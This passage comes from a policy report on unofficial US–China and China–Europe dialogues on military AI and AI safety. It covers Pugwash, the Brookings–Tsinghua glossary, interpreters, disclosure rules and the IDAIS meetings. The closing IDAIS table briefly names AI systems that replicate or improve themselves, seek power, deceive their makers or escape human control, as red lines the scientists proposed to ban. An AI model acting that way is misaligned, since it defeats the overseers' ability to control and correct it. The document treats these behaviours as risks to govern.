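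Much else happened before the treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments in 1962, and the American journalist Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Pugwash had no visible effect in 1958, when it might have hoped for one. Ten days after the scientists presented their declaration in Vienna, Khrushchev ended his suspension of tests, which the United States and Britain had not matched. Rubinson has even argued that scientists on both sides, some of them at Pugwash, helped preserve the logic of nuclear deterrence and so made a complete test ban impossible.

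Kraft and Sachse doubt that historians can settle the question, because Pugwash scientists preferred talking to writing and many government files remain secret. Kraft and Sachse suggest that the organization's long life is a sign of its usefulness. Its survival is weak evidence of influence, since an organization can last because its members value it, but it does suggest that people on both sides kept finding the meetings worth attending.

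### What other dialogues can copy

Almost any dialogue could reasonably have equal numbers from each side on the committee that picks the guests, and send its records to both governments at once. Guest and colleagues advise organizers of AI safety dialogues to find non-partisan funders, and the Eaton affair supports this advice. It also suggests finding them before the first meeting, because Dodd still used the connection to Eaton after the scientists had ended it. Organizers need not exclude people with close ties to a state. Guest and colleagues cite the Soviet scientists at Pugwash as a precedent for including Chinese participants in AI dialogues.

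Other advantages are harder to reproduce. In the 1950s leading nuclear physicists were a small group who knew one another's work, often from before the war. Governments were also already negotiating over technical questions raised by the test ban, such as how to detect an underground explosion, so there were negotiators who could use a good idea. When a subject has no official talks, experts can come up with an equally useful idea and find that no official is responsible for considering it.

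AI researchers face a further difficulty in speaking freely. Guest and colleagues warn that participants might spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems, and that institutions may not let their researchers attend because of this risk. They suggest rules against sharing technical specifics and more discussion of general concepts. That would protect secrets, but it would also remove some of the detailed technical work that gave Pugwash scientists reason to think they could help.

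## Brookings and Tsinghua: two national teams with no outside facilitator

Pugwash had a joint committee instead of an outside facilitator. A dialogue between Americans and Chinese on AI and national security, running since October 2019, seems to have neither. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, organizes one team, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing organizes the other. Each team has its own head, and the participants' accounts mention no third party.

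### Fourteen rounds

Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) is the transcript of a public event where members of both teams described how their dialogue began. In July 2019, Tsinghua held a session on AI at an international forum. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, says Brookings then asked the center's chair, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, for a dialogue between the two countries. Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, worried about an arms race in which each side would build up its military AI because it could not tell what the other intended.

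By January 2025 the teams had met 11 times, and Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's former head of policy, had led the Americans for about two years. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds by June 2026. The teams meet in neutral countries, and met by video during the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings, according to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a Brookings commentary from just before the official talks of May 2024. Minderoo belongs to the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest.

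According to the same commentary, the teams had by then agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the rules on sparing civilians and keeping harm proportionate, and should operate under human oversight or control. They had also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Two governments could accept all these principles and still disagree about whether a particular weapon complies.

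The teams' glossary is meant to expose that kind of disagreement. For each term, such as "autonomous weapons systems" or "lethality", they compared the definitions that agencies in each country had published instead of writing one that both could accept. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, says that when the two teams discussed "meaningful human control", they wanted to find out why they defined it differently. A merged definition would have looked like more of an achievement, but it might have hidden the difference until a crisis exposed it.

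### How the two teams do a facilitator's work

Without an outside facilitator, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams themselves have to set the rules, choose the problems and keep the discussion from turning into speeches. They do this mostly by exchanging papers, taking turns and sometimes mixing their members.

The two teams agreed at the start to keep the dialogue private, and they published nothing about it for several years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it understood a topic. Meserole thinks the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If Americans believe that the Chinese military doesn't see the dangers, they have a reason to skip safeguards themselves to avoid falling behind, and the Chinese can reason the same way. A good memo weakens that argument, because people cannot easily describe failures they don't understand. But it shows only what its writers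 know, and their armed forces may still skip safeguards.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at the Hoover Institution, brought in scenarios. The first ones were simple hypotheticals, but they already included AI and nuclear weapons. At later in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell whether an accident was China's or America's, which stopped players from defending their own country's conduct.

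The teams took turns supplying these cases. Schneider found that each side's choices showed what it feared most, and that the two sides' choices differed. An outside facilitator could have written such cases too, but the teams would have learned less from them about what each side feared.

The format also lets each team choose people its own government will listen to, and neither team has to wonder whose side a facilitator is on. Work continues between rounds as well. Xiao describes a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts who meet among themselves, including people who cannot attend every session with the Americans.

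Without an outside facilitator, the teams have no one who can comment on both of them, as Peter Jones did with the two groups that misread each other's politics. The two team heads could do so jointly, but only if both had noticed the problem. The teams also have no one who can talk privately with each side and learn that both would accept an idea neither wants to propose first.

Ryan Hass and David Edelman, two former American officials on the Brookings team, describe the results in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation recorded that summer. Hass calls progress "jagged" because some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then one achieves a lot. A facilitator would probably matter most in the stalled meetings, and the published accounts don't explain how the teams started making progress again.

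Edelman says the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust, while Xiao said in 2025 that it had built trust among the experts. Both could be right, since Edelman was talking about the two governments. Mutual interest is enough to bring people to a session on accidental war, which neither country wants. It helps less where the countries want opposite things, as with American controls on chip exports, and Xiao admits that new sanctions made the meetings harder.

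The funder, Forrest, could also have become a problem, as Cyrus Eaton did for Pugwash, but nothing in the participants' accounts suggests that he chose the topics or the guests. He did open the 2025 event with a speech on the dangers of military AI and a slogan of his own, "no harm to citizens". But he spoke in public, and Kahl thanked him by name and stressed Brookings' independence.

### Where CISS stands

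Tsinghua founded CISS in November 2018, less than a year before the dialogue began. Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes the center as a university think tank that carries out research commissioned by the Chinese ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance.

These commissions would be awkward for a third party, but they are partly an advantage for CISS, which is one of the two sides. A center that already writes for the foreign ministry can get an idea to officials there, as the Soviet scientists at Pugwash could in Moscow. The drawback, also similar to Pugwash, is that an American may not know whether a Chinese colleague is offering a personal opinion or a position that a ministry has already approved. Schneider pointed out in 2025 that Washington had published policies on military AI while the teams were still waiting for comparable statements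 from the Chinese side. A Chinese expert who explains Chinese practice may therefore be disclosing something that isn't public, while an American can cite a published document.

Brookings is not detached either. In commentary before the 2024 talks, it noted America's lead in military AI and advised Washington to build support among allies "for its vision". Xiao, writing before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, told Washington to stop treating China exclusively as a rival. Either text would have disqualified a neutral facilitator, but here each team expects the other to have a national view and can allow for it.

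### The China–Europe dialogues

In 2024 and 2025 CISS also held four dialogues with European experts, this time in partnership with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a professional mediation organization in Geneva that has more than 300 staff and lists impartiality among its principles. These meetings are a natural place to check whether professional facilitation makes a large difference.

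The published summary lists HD as a co-host but does not specify who chaired the sessions, how HD's staff intervened or whether they met either side privately. HD's role was also less clear than a mediator's usually is, because CISS was the Chinese host and HD may have had to bring together the European side as well as manage the process.

The method resembled the one the Americans and Chinese used. The experts first sorted the risks into categories and then worked through two scenarios. In one, a military AI system at sea misidentifies a civilian ship, and the countries involved have no agreed way to resolve the incident. The other asked who is responsible when an AI-enabled weapon in a war zone does something nobody intended. The experts then discussed measures to build confidence, such as telling each other promptly about incidents and technical flaws.

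According to the summary, participants consistently agreed that the risks are urgent and that the dialogue should continue, but almost anyone who accepts an invitation to a fourth meeting would agree with both points. The summary also mentions differences in priorities and perspectives without identifying them, so a reader cannot tell whether Chinese and European experts disagreed about autonomous weapons or only about the order of the agenda.

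The Chinese edition, Tsinghua CISS's *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告* (2026), claims less agreement in one place. The English text says participants "identified a common set of risks", while the Chinese says they discussed risk issues, then gives much the same list. Both editions propose inviting officials as observers. The English names defense, foreign policy and governance institutions, while the Chinese says only "official representatives". Such observers might help ideas reach governments, but Kelman's ground rules excluded observers.

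In the published accounts, the dialogue without a mediator reached more specific agreements than the one with a mediator. This is poor evidence against mediators, because the Americans and Chinese had met nine times before Brookings published their list, and Europe is not one state with one military policy. HD may also have done good work that the hosts chose not to describe.

### The official talks

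The two governments have moved in and out of official talks while the unofficial ones continued:

- In May 2024 officials met in Geneva, with the mismatched agendas already described. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation.
- In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start official talks on AI, according to Xiao and her colleagues at CISS. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two discussed the idea without formalizing it.
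- On September 20, 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's Commerce Ministry described the AI discussion in that month's trade talks as the countries' "first dialogue" on the subject under their trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.
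- On September 26, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue, with a round in November, and a channel for incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.
- On November 19 Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. There Trump opposed global rules on AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

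On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for that month, but by early December there was no clear public sign that it had taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China calls the talks an AI dialogue and the White House calls them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and that neither government has said who will staff the incident channel or what counts as an incident.

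### Did the unofficial dialogue influence the official one?

The participants' best claim to influence concerns the nuclear agreement of November 2024. Kahl said in 2025 that the principle had emerged as common ground in the dialogue and that the team was proud to see the presidents endorse it. Forrest went further and said the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary".

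The dialogue came early enough to have had an influence, since Brookings had put the principle in print by spring 2024 and the teams published the glossary that August. But the Pentagon had already committed the United States to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, when Kahl was its head of policy, so the American team may well have taken the idea from the government. If the meetings changed anything, it was more likely in Beijing, where CISS had the contacts to pass on a paper. Historians studying Pugwash found Topchiev's letters to the Soviet leadership, but nobody has published anything similar for this dialogue. The glossary seems an unlikely cause, since its first six terms were about weapons and automation and the teams had agreed on the nuclear principle before it appeared.

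A second claim is that years of quiet meetings helped the governments become confident enough to talk officially. The meetings may have helped bring the two sides to Geneva, but the talks there failed over mismatched expectations, a problem the two teams had spent five years learning to avoid. Either the officials did not ask for the teams' advice, or the advice did not help.

The dialogue's influence on the proposed incident channel is harder to judge. In their June 2026 collection, Xiao and colleagues recommended stronger communication about major AI incidents, and Washington proposed such a channel three months later. But the idea was widely discussed by then, and CISS advises the Chinese side. Sun Chenghao, another CISS fellow, told Lim and Kok that the channel requires only that the two countries recognize shared vulnerabilities, not that they trust each other first. That is close to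 Edelman's description of the dialogue, but people who have worked together for years can agree about a policy without having caused it.

Edelman claims only that outsiders can explore where policies might overlap, since officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions, and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. That deniability makes influence almost impossible to prove, because a government that uses an idea has no reason to say where it came from. Unofficial dialogue also doesn't replace a decision by national leaders. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, argues in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that an official dialogue matters because it shows that China's leaders have approved the engagement.

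The glossary may get a fairer test in the official talks. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary based partly on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators and with Track II participants, lists definitions first among the likely topics. Before either government can report a "major risk" or a "serious loss of control", each has to know what the other means by these terms. If the negotiators start from the teams' comparisons of terms, there will at last be a document whose influence can be traced.

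## The US–China talks on military AI: interpreters and reports to governments

While Brookings and Tsinghua worked on their glossary, other Americans and Chinese had the same trouble with words. Some of them met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva, to discuss how armed forces should test weapons that use AI. The fullest account, DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, is based on interviews with Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and another American participant, a former senior official who did not want to be named.

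### Who convened the talks, and whose text is the code?

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), which also co-hosted the China–Europe meetings, ran a related project, probably a few years earlier. For two years it consulted experts in person and online about limits on AI-enabled weapons. They were academics and former officials from the United States, China, Europe and Latin America, and HD lists intelligence and weapons design among their backgrounds. Some had attended the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. HD wanted to get away from the public positions people take at those talks and see whether a discreet process could lead to common ground before these weapons became too common to limit.

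That aim rests on the opinion that some limits would be worth having and that time is short. HD was therefore not neutral about military AI, though it could still be impartial between the Americans and the Chinese.

The consultation produced a draft code of conduct. The release notice from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, reports that the experts agreed considering restrictions like those in the draft could make the weapons safer. An expert could agree with that and still object to every restriction in the draft. HD convened the talks and released the draft, so the draft is best described as HD's text, written after consulting experts. It does not commit either government, and HD's list of participants includes no serving officials.

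DefenseScoop does not name the convener of the Thailand meeting. The most likely candidate is INHR, a group that runs an international dialogue on military AI. INHR's notice for a UN side event, *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), dates that dialogue to 2018, and the unnamed official says someone first proposed AI as a topic for the series in about the same year. The Americans went to Thailand intending to finalize standards for testing military AI, and that December a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper on the same subject. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, summarizes the white paper and refers readers to INHR for the full text.

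HD's consultation may have been an earlier stage of the same series. When Shanahan joined, around 2020, the participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. HD and CNAS also describe their processes in nearly the same words. The same people may have moved from one convener to another, or one organization may have borrowed the other's description. The participants presumably knew who was responsible for the process in Thailand, but outsiders don't, so they cannot judge whether the convener had a stake in the result.

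The white paper lists 22 practices. One is for armed forces to look for new hazards before they move an AI weapon to a different setting, since software that works in a desert may fail in a harbor. Another concerns accidents, and its origin is unusually easy to trace.

In one role-play between two countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", a faulty algorithm caused one country's weapon to kill a pilot from the other. The players realized that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible could show how carefully it had tested the weapon. The former official thinks the exercise convinced the Chinese participants that general principles were not enough. The former official is American and is describing how the American side won an argument, so a Chinese participant might give a different account.

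Neither country would let the other investigate an accident like the invented plane crash on its own territory, so the Americans wanted standards for a national investigation that the other side could trust. The white paper proposes that governments consider such standards. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), an unsigned longer version of the same 22 practices, lists the questions left for governments to settle: which incidents call for an investigation, how to protect classified information, how to fix the fault and how much to disclose.

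### Talking past each other

Shanahan recalls that the Americans took some time to realize that the Chinese defined lethal autonomous weapons differently. He says the two sides talked past each other until both put their definitions in writing.

The two governments' published definitions of autonomous weapons may explain what went wrong. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China described them as weapons that act without human control for a whole mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and keep learning by themselves. The Pentagon's definition requires only that a weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A drone that selects and attacks targets by itself but has an off switch meets the American definition but not the Chinese one. An American and a Chinese expert could therefore both support a ban on autonomous weapons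 while having quite different weapons in mind.

The two sides' terms may not match in translation, and a dictionary does not solve this. Shanahan explains that where the Americans said "system", the Chinese might say "platform", or at least the translation came out that way. In English, military people usually call a ship, aircraft or vehicle that carries weapons a platform, while a system can also include software and the people who run it. If a rule requires tests of every "platform", it may not cover a targeting program on a computer at headquarters.

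Other participants met the same difficulty. In early 2024 Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who had joined unofficial talks of this kind, told Magnier for *Nuclear weapons and poison pills* that both sides were intent on defining an autonomous weapon. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, by Xiao and Zhu, describes a terminology group, apparently the one that Tsinghua and Brookings set up, which agreed on 25 terms but could not settle the difference between autonomy and intelligence. A naval mine, for example, acts by itself without being intelligent, while a program that only recommends targets to an officer may still be intelligent.

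Written definitions help partly because they slow people down. A listener who hears a familiar word in conversation tends not to question its meaning, and an interpreter without a glossary has about a second to choose between "safety" and "security" for the Chinese word *anquan*. Someone who reads both languages can compare the two written versions and notice that the word can mean either.

### Consecutive and simultaneous interpretation

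In consecutive interpretation, the speaker pauses every minute or two so the interpreter can repeat the passage in the other language from notes. This needs no equipment, and the interpreter can ask what a word means before translating it. But it nearly doubles the time a discussion takes. A 90-minute session has room for about 45 minutes of original speech, or less than four minutes for each of twelve participants.

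The pauses also make quick exchanges difficult, because participants may lose track of the discussion while the interpreter translates an objection. A participant who understands both languages hears every statement twice and has longer to prepare a reply. Guest and colleagues note that AI experts in China often know English well, and American experts probably know Chinese less often, so the Chinese side will usually get the extra thinking time.

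In simultaneous interpretation, the interpreters sit in a soundproof booth and speak a few seconds behind the speaker, while participants listen through earpieces, so the conversation runs at almost normal speed. The work is exhausting, so interpreters normally share a booth and take turns of about half an hour, and the organizers have to pay for more people as well as the equipment. An interpreter in a booth has no time to ask whether "platform" includes software and has to guess, without the listeners knowing. Only one person can speak at a time, or the interpreters cannot follow. The sound also passes through microphones and transmitters, so somebody could record it.

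A facilitator can use both methods at one meeting, with simultaneous interpretation for presentations and general discussion, and consecutive interpretation for definitions, draft text, and any remark that seems to have given offense. The former official remembers a discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75 percent. When the Americans asked whether a 25 percent risk of an accident was acceptable, he asked whether the cost would be one dead American. Years later, the American still could not tell whether the man had been joking. An accurate translation would not have settled the question, but a facilitator might have by stopping the meeting to ask him what he meant.

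The quality of interpreting depends largely on preparation. Guest and colleagues advise organizers to look for interpreters who know the subject, such as machine learning, as well as both languages. Even good interpreters need the papers, acronyms and a draft glossary well before the meeting, and an hour with an engineer who can explain what the terms refer to. They should also see any large numbers in advance, because Chinese groups digits in ten thousands and English in thousands. An interpreter who hears a figure for computing power has to regroup it while listening to the next sentence.

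Organizers can avoid some of this trouble by inviting only people who speak excellent English. Guest and colleagues warn that this would exclude some promising participants. It would also favor Chinese experts with long experience abroad, who may not be the experts their military listens to. Translation software costs less than a team of interpreters, but it sends a confidential conversation through a company's servers unless the organizers run it on their own machines.

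### What interpreters know and what they add

Interpreters hear everything, including what one side says in a caucus. The International Association of Conference Interpreters binds its members to strict secrecy about any meeting that is not open to the public. Not every interpreter belongs to it, so a convener should put the same duty in each contract. The convener should also collect or destroy the interpreters' notes at the end of each day. If each delegation brings its own interpreter, the two can check each other's work, but each may have an employer at home who expects a report.

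There seems to be no published study of interpreters in technical talks between Americans and Chinese. The closest evidence comes from the Balkans. Todorova (2016), in *Interpreting conflict mediation in Kosovo and Macedonia*, surveyed 86 professional interpreters, 73 of them from Macedonia. She also interviewed two interpreters from the 2001 talks that ended the fighting in Macedonia, and two international mediators.

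Of those surveyed, 73 percent thought interpreters should remain invisible, yet about 60 percent thought the interpreter's role in mediation was often or always crucial. The interviews help explain this apparent contradiction. One interpreter said interpreters could act as a bridge during breaks and were very often asked by their employers what they thought of the issues. The other sometimes gave personal opinions in private conversations. Both interpreters and one of the two mediators wanted the same interpreter to stay throughout a process. The other mediator did not trust interpreters in a conflict.

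Todorova found the respondents through personal contacts. The survey records what interpreters believe about their work, so it cannot show whether a different interpreter would have changed the outcome of any talks. Still, it shows that a facilitator who assumes interpreters only translate will miss part of what happens in a meeting. Although 67 percent of respondents said they needed mediation skills, only 15 percent had any training in them.

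Todorova goes further and compares interpreters to the biased mediators whom Saadia Touval defended. She argues that an interpreter close to one side may help by making that side more willing to trust the process. The comparison has a serious weakness, because parties can allow for a mediator's bias only when they know about it and can judge the mediator's advice for themselves. A participant who does not speak Chinese cannot tell when an interpreter has softened a refusal into a doubt.

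A bilingual facilitator is very useful because they can catch such mistakes, but interpreting as well as facilitating causes problems. A facilitator who is working out how to translate a sentence about sensor fusion is not watching who has stopped talking. The group may also be unable to tell the translation from the facilitator's own comments. If a Chinese engineer says that a proposal is "hard to accept" and the facilitator translates this as "needs more discussion", the facilitator has changed one side's position without anyone noticing.

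Participants who interpret for their colleagues cause different problems, because they have their own country's case to make and they speak about twice as often as anyone else. A junior researcher may also hesitate to translate a retired general's rudeness accurately. Having a participant interpret a few words over dinner does little harm, but in the sessions bilingual participants are more useful raising a hand when a translation seems wrong.

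Facilitators should also tell everyone at the start which languages they understand. If Chinese delegates whisper to each other in front of an American facilitator and learn on the last day that the facilitator speaks Mandarin, they will wonder what else they weren't told.

### Four ways a government can learn what was said

Before going to Thailand, the American team met officials from the Pentagon's offices for policy and emerging technology, and it planned to meet them again afterwards. The former official said that former officials usually tell old colleagues over a beer about a meeting and hope that the Chinese do the same.

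He also assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans. "That's okay," he said. "We actually want to impart information." It would help if an intelligence officer's report carried the American argument to Beijing faster than a professor could.

This attitude is sensible for a message that the Americans had planned to deliver. It is less suited to things people say by accident, and it conflates several kinds of reporting that a facilitator needs to keep apart. Suppose a retired American colonel hears a Chinese professor mention that ship-recognition software often mistakes fishing boats for small warships in fog.

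In an open debriefing, the colonel goes home and tells a Pentagon official that experts from both countries worry about recognition errors in bad weather. The Chatham House Rule allows such conversations, and everyone at the meeting knew they would happen.

If the colonel names the professor, the debriefing becomes attributed reporting and breaks the rule. Mentioning "a professor who used to design naval radar" breaks it just as badly if only one person at the meeting fits that description. With six or eight people on each side, almost any detail will identify somebody.

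A government tasks a participant when it gives them something to do, such as getting an answer or delivering a message. If a Pentagon official asked an American colonel beforehand to find out how Chinese software copes with fog, then a colonel who raises the subject in a friendly way at lunch is asking partly on the Pentagon's behalf.

Covert collection involves deception about who someone is or what they are doing. An intelligence officer may attend as a translator, as a KGB officer did at Pugwash. Someone may also secretly record a participant, copy their laptop or try to recruit them.

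The hardest distinction to make is between briefing officials and taking assignments from them. If an official hears the team's plans and says it would be interesting to know how the Chinese test their software, the official has not given an order, but the team will probably ask. DefenseScoop reports only that the Americans discussed their plans with the Pentagon, which could mean anything from a courtesy briefing to the Pentagon giving them a list of questions to ask.

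Contact with officials is normal in this kind of work. The United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded, advises in an explainer that outsiders should be encouraged to share their insights with officials. It considers these dialogues most successful when they have some connection to formal policy.

Chinese participants have similar contacts. In June 2026, a delegation from Tsinghua's CISS met China's disarmament ambassador while it was in Geneva for a UN conference, according to the CISS website (CISS, 2026). Such meetings look much the same on both sides, but the legal risks for attendees differ.

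### What the law says on each side

Americans who take part in these talks sometimes worry about the Logan Act. The 1799 law forbids citizens to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. Prosecutors have indicted only two people under it, in 1803 and 1852, and convicted neither. An engineer explaining testing methods to Chinese professors is very far from what the law forbids, though advising a Chinese ministry on how to resist American export controls would come closer. In practice, the Act is mostly an accusation by political opponents, which can still hurt a career.

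The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 is more likely to matter. It requires people to register with the Justice Department if they do political or publicity work in the United States at the request, or under the direction, of a foreign government or organization. The exemption for academic work does not cover political work by academics. Attending a workshop does not in itself require registration, but a participant who later lobbies Congress for a proposal at a Chinese institute's request might have to register, especially if the institute is also paying them.

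A separate criminal statute punishes people who act in the United States under a foreign government's direction without notifying the attorney general. In February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under both laws to conduct that resembles traditional espionage. That instruction made charges against an ordinary participant less likely, though a later attorney general can reverse it. Former officials must also protect classified information for life. Under American export rules, telling a foreigner controlled technical details counts as an export, even in conversation.

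Chinese participants face broader laws and heavier risks. Since July 2023, China's Counter-Espionage Law has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests" as well as state secrets. The law does not define that phrase, so participants cannot easily tell which facts it covers. A revised state secrets law took effect on May 1, 2024, weeks before the Thailand meeting. It requires people with access to secrets to get approval before traveling abroad, restricts them for a period after they leave their posts, and adds protection for "work secrets", official matters that are not state secrets but would cause harm if disclosed. A retired Chinese officer who describes how a weapon failed in testing could be breaking one of these laws, even if a public audit contains the same kind of fact about an American weapon.

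China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires citizens and organizations to support intelligence work. Travelers can generally refuse when American agencies ask for a voluntary interview, but a Chinese professor may not be able to refuse a similar request from Chinese agencies. The law does not mean that every Chinese participant collects information for the state, but a facilitator should not ask Chinese participants to promise never to cooperate with their intelligence services. They cannot lawfully keep that promise, so it protects nobody and may put them in danger.

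### What a facilitator can promise

Facilitators can promise to keep no recording, limit who sees the notes, hold interpreters and staff to the same rules as everyone else, and tell both governments the same things about the meeting. If they find out that a participant has broken the rules, they can remove that person.

Facilitators cannot promise that nobody is collecting information, or that every participant will keep to the Chatham House Rule. They also cannot protect their own notes from a court. Researchers at Boston College recorded interviews with former Northern Irish paramilitaries and assured them that the interviews would stay secret until they died. In 2011 the British authorities requested some of the tapes under a treaty, and after a long fight in the American courts the college had to hand over several. Workshop notes have no special legal protection either, so they are safest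 if they don't record who was speaking.

It is better for a facilitator to admit these limits at the start. A Chinese participant who believes the reassurance that "nothing will leave this room" may take a risk that the facilitator cannot protect them from.

### When the talks are a way to learn about China

In July 2026 former American officials defended the planned government talks on AI as useful to national security. One of them, Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society audience that talking gives Americans "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She asked how Americans would understand China's vulnerabilities without talks, "much less how to exploit it".

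The argument is aimed at Americans who think any dialogue with China is a gift to China, and it may well persuade some of them. Chu was discussing talks between governments, where each side expects the other to look for an advantage. The argument is also honest. Chinese officials surely assume that Americans learn from these meetings, just as the American in Thailand assumed that the Chinese do.

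The word "exploit" still damages unofficial talks. The memos that Chris Meserole valued most in the Brookings dialogue were about how AI systems fail, which is also what an enemy most wants to know. An American who learns that Chinese software confuses fishing boats with warships in fog can suggest better tests to prevent accidental attacks on trawlers, but could also advise the US Navy to hide its ships among trawlers in bad weather. The professor who mentioned the fog cannot control how the Americans use the information.

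Public remarks of this kind can also harm people who never heard them. A Chinese security official who wants to stop a scholar from traveling to the next workshop can quote the former American diplomat as justification. The scholar may still be allowed to go, but only if they say nothing that hasn't already been published. The Americans would then lose the candor that made the talks informative.

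Americans can learn other things from these talks without making that problem worse. In the July 2026 podcast, David Edelman told Brookings that it was important to hear from Beijing that technology was moving too fast for the Chinese government to keep up. This is an insight into Chinese thinking that the Chinese had presumably chosen to share. A former official defending unofficial talks in public can describe what each side fears and intends without discussing either side's weaknesses.

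### Disclosure rules that people can keep

Founders Pledge, an organization that advises donors, suggests that organizers of such dialogues keep the relevant governments informed, put some topics off limits and ask for evidence when someone makes a claim about a weapon. It also recommends debriefing participants afterwards about what to believe and what might be exaggerated. However, a facilitator who privately tells the Americans which Chinese claims to doubt has started working for one side. To avoid this, the debriefing could take place with everyone present, or each side could hold its own without the facilitator.

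A convener could send rules like these with the invitation:

1. You may tell your government what people discussed, and you should assume that everyone else will. Do not name or describe the person who said it, even to officials.
2. If an official has given you a question to ask or a message to deliver, say so when you use it. You do not have to name the official.
3. Tell the organizers who employs you, who is paying for your trip and whether you hold any government contract. They will give everyone the same list.
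4. Do not share classified information, controlled technical details or anything your own law forbids you to disclose. You may decline any question without giving a reason, and nobody may press you.
5. Nobody records the sessions. The organizers will keep one set of notes without names, show it to both sides in both languages and destroy the rest.
6. The facilitator will disclose any meetings with either government about the dialogue, and will give both governments the same written summary.
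7. If the organizers learn of a breach, they will tell both delegations before the next session.

The second rule will be the hardest to keep. An American can usually disclose that a question came from the Pentagon, while a Chinese participant may regard a conversation with a ministry as a work secret. If only the Americans disclose, they will look like the side with something to hide. At the opening session, the facilitator can reduce this problem by asking everyone to treat every question as one an official might have suggested. People who can say more can still do so, and silence does not count against anyone.

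The fourth rule protects the professor with the fog only if the facilitator applies it promptly. When a speaker stops mid-sentence while describing how a weapon performed, the facilitator should move on to the next person without asking the speaker to finish.

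## The International Dialogues on AI Safety: a convener with strong views on risk

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) start from the belief that advanced AI could escape human control or help people kill on a huge scale. This belief is more disputed than the aim of the military talks, to stop weapons from causing accidents, which almost nobody opposes. Senior scientists from China and the West have met five times since October 2023, and each meeting has produced a joint statement. The Safe AI Forum, a small American nonprofit, runs the series. Its stated purpose is to reduce extreme risks from AI, and its staff have signed statements alongside the guests.

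The Forum is therefore not neutral about AI risk. It could still be fair to both China and the West, or to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, but it might well manage only one of these.

### Five meetings

Four computer scientists started the dialogues. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Ya-Qin Zhang, also at Tsinghua, is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). They held the first meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit.

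| Meeting | Partners | Topic | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | CHAI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Extreme risks in general | Register powerful models, and shut down any that cross agreed red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Where the red lines should be | Ban systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their makers, or help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
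| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | How to enforce the red lines | Emergency agreements between national authorities, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive people or escape control | Safety checks before and after release, red lines that others can verify, systems that are safe by design |
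| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Attacks by terrorists, criminals and individuals using AI | Joint efforts by states to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

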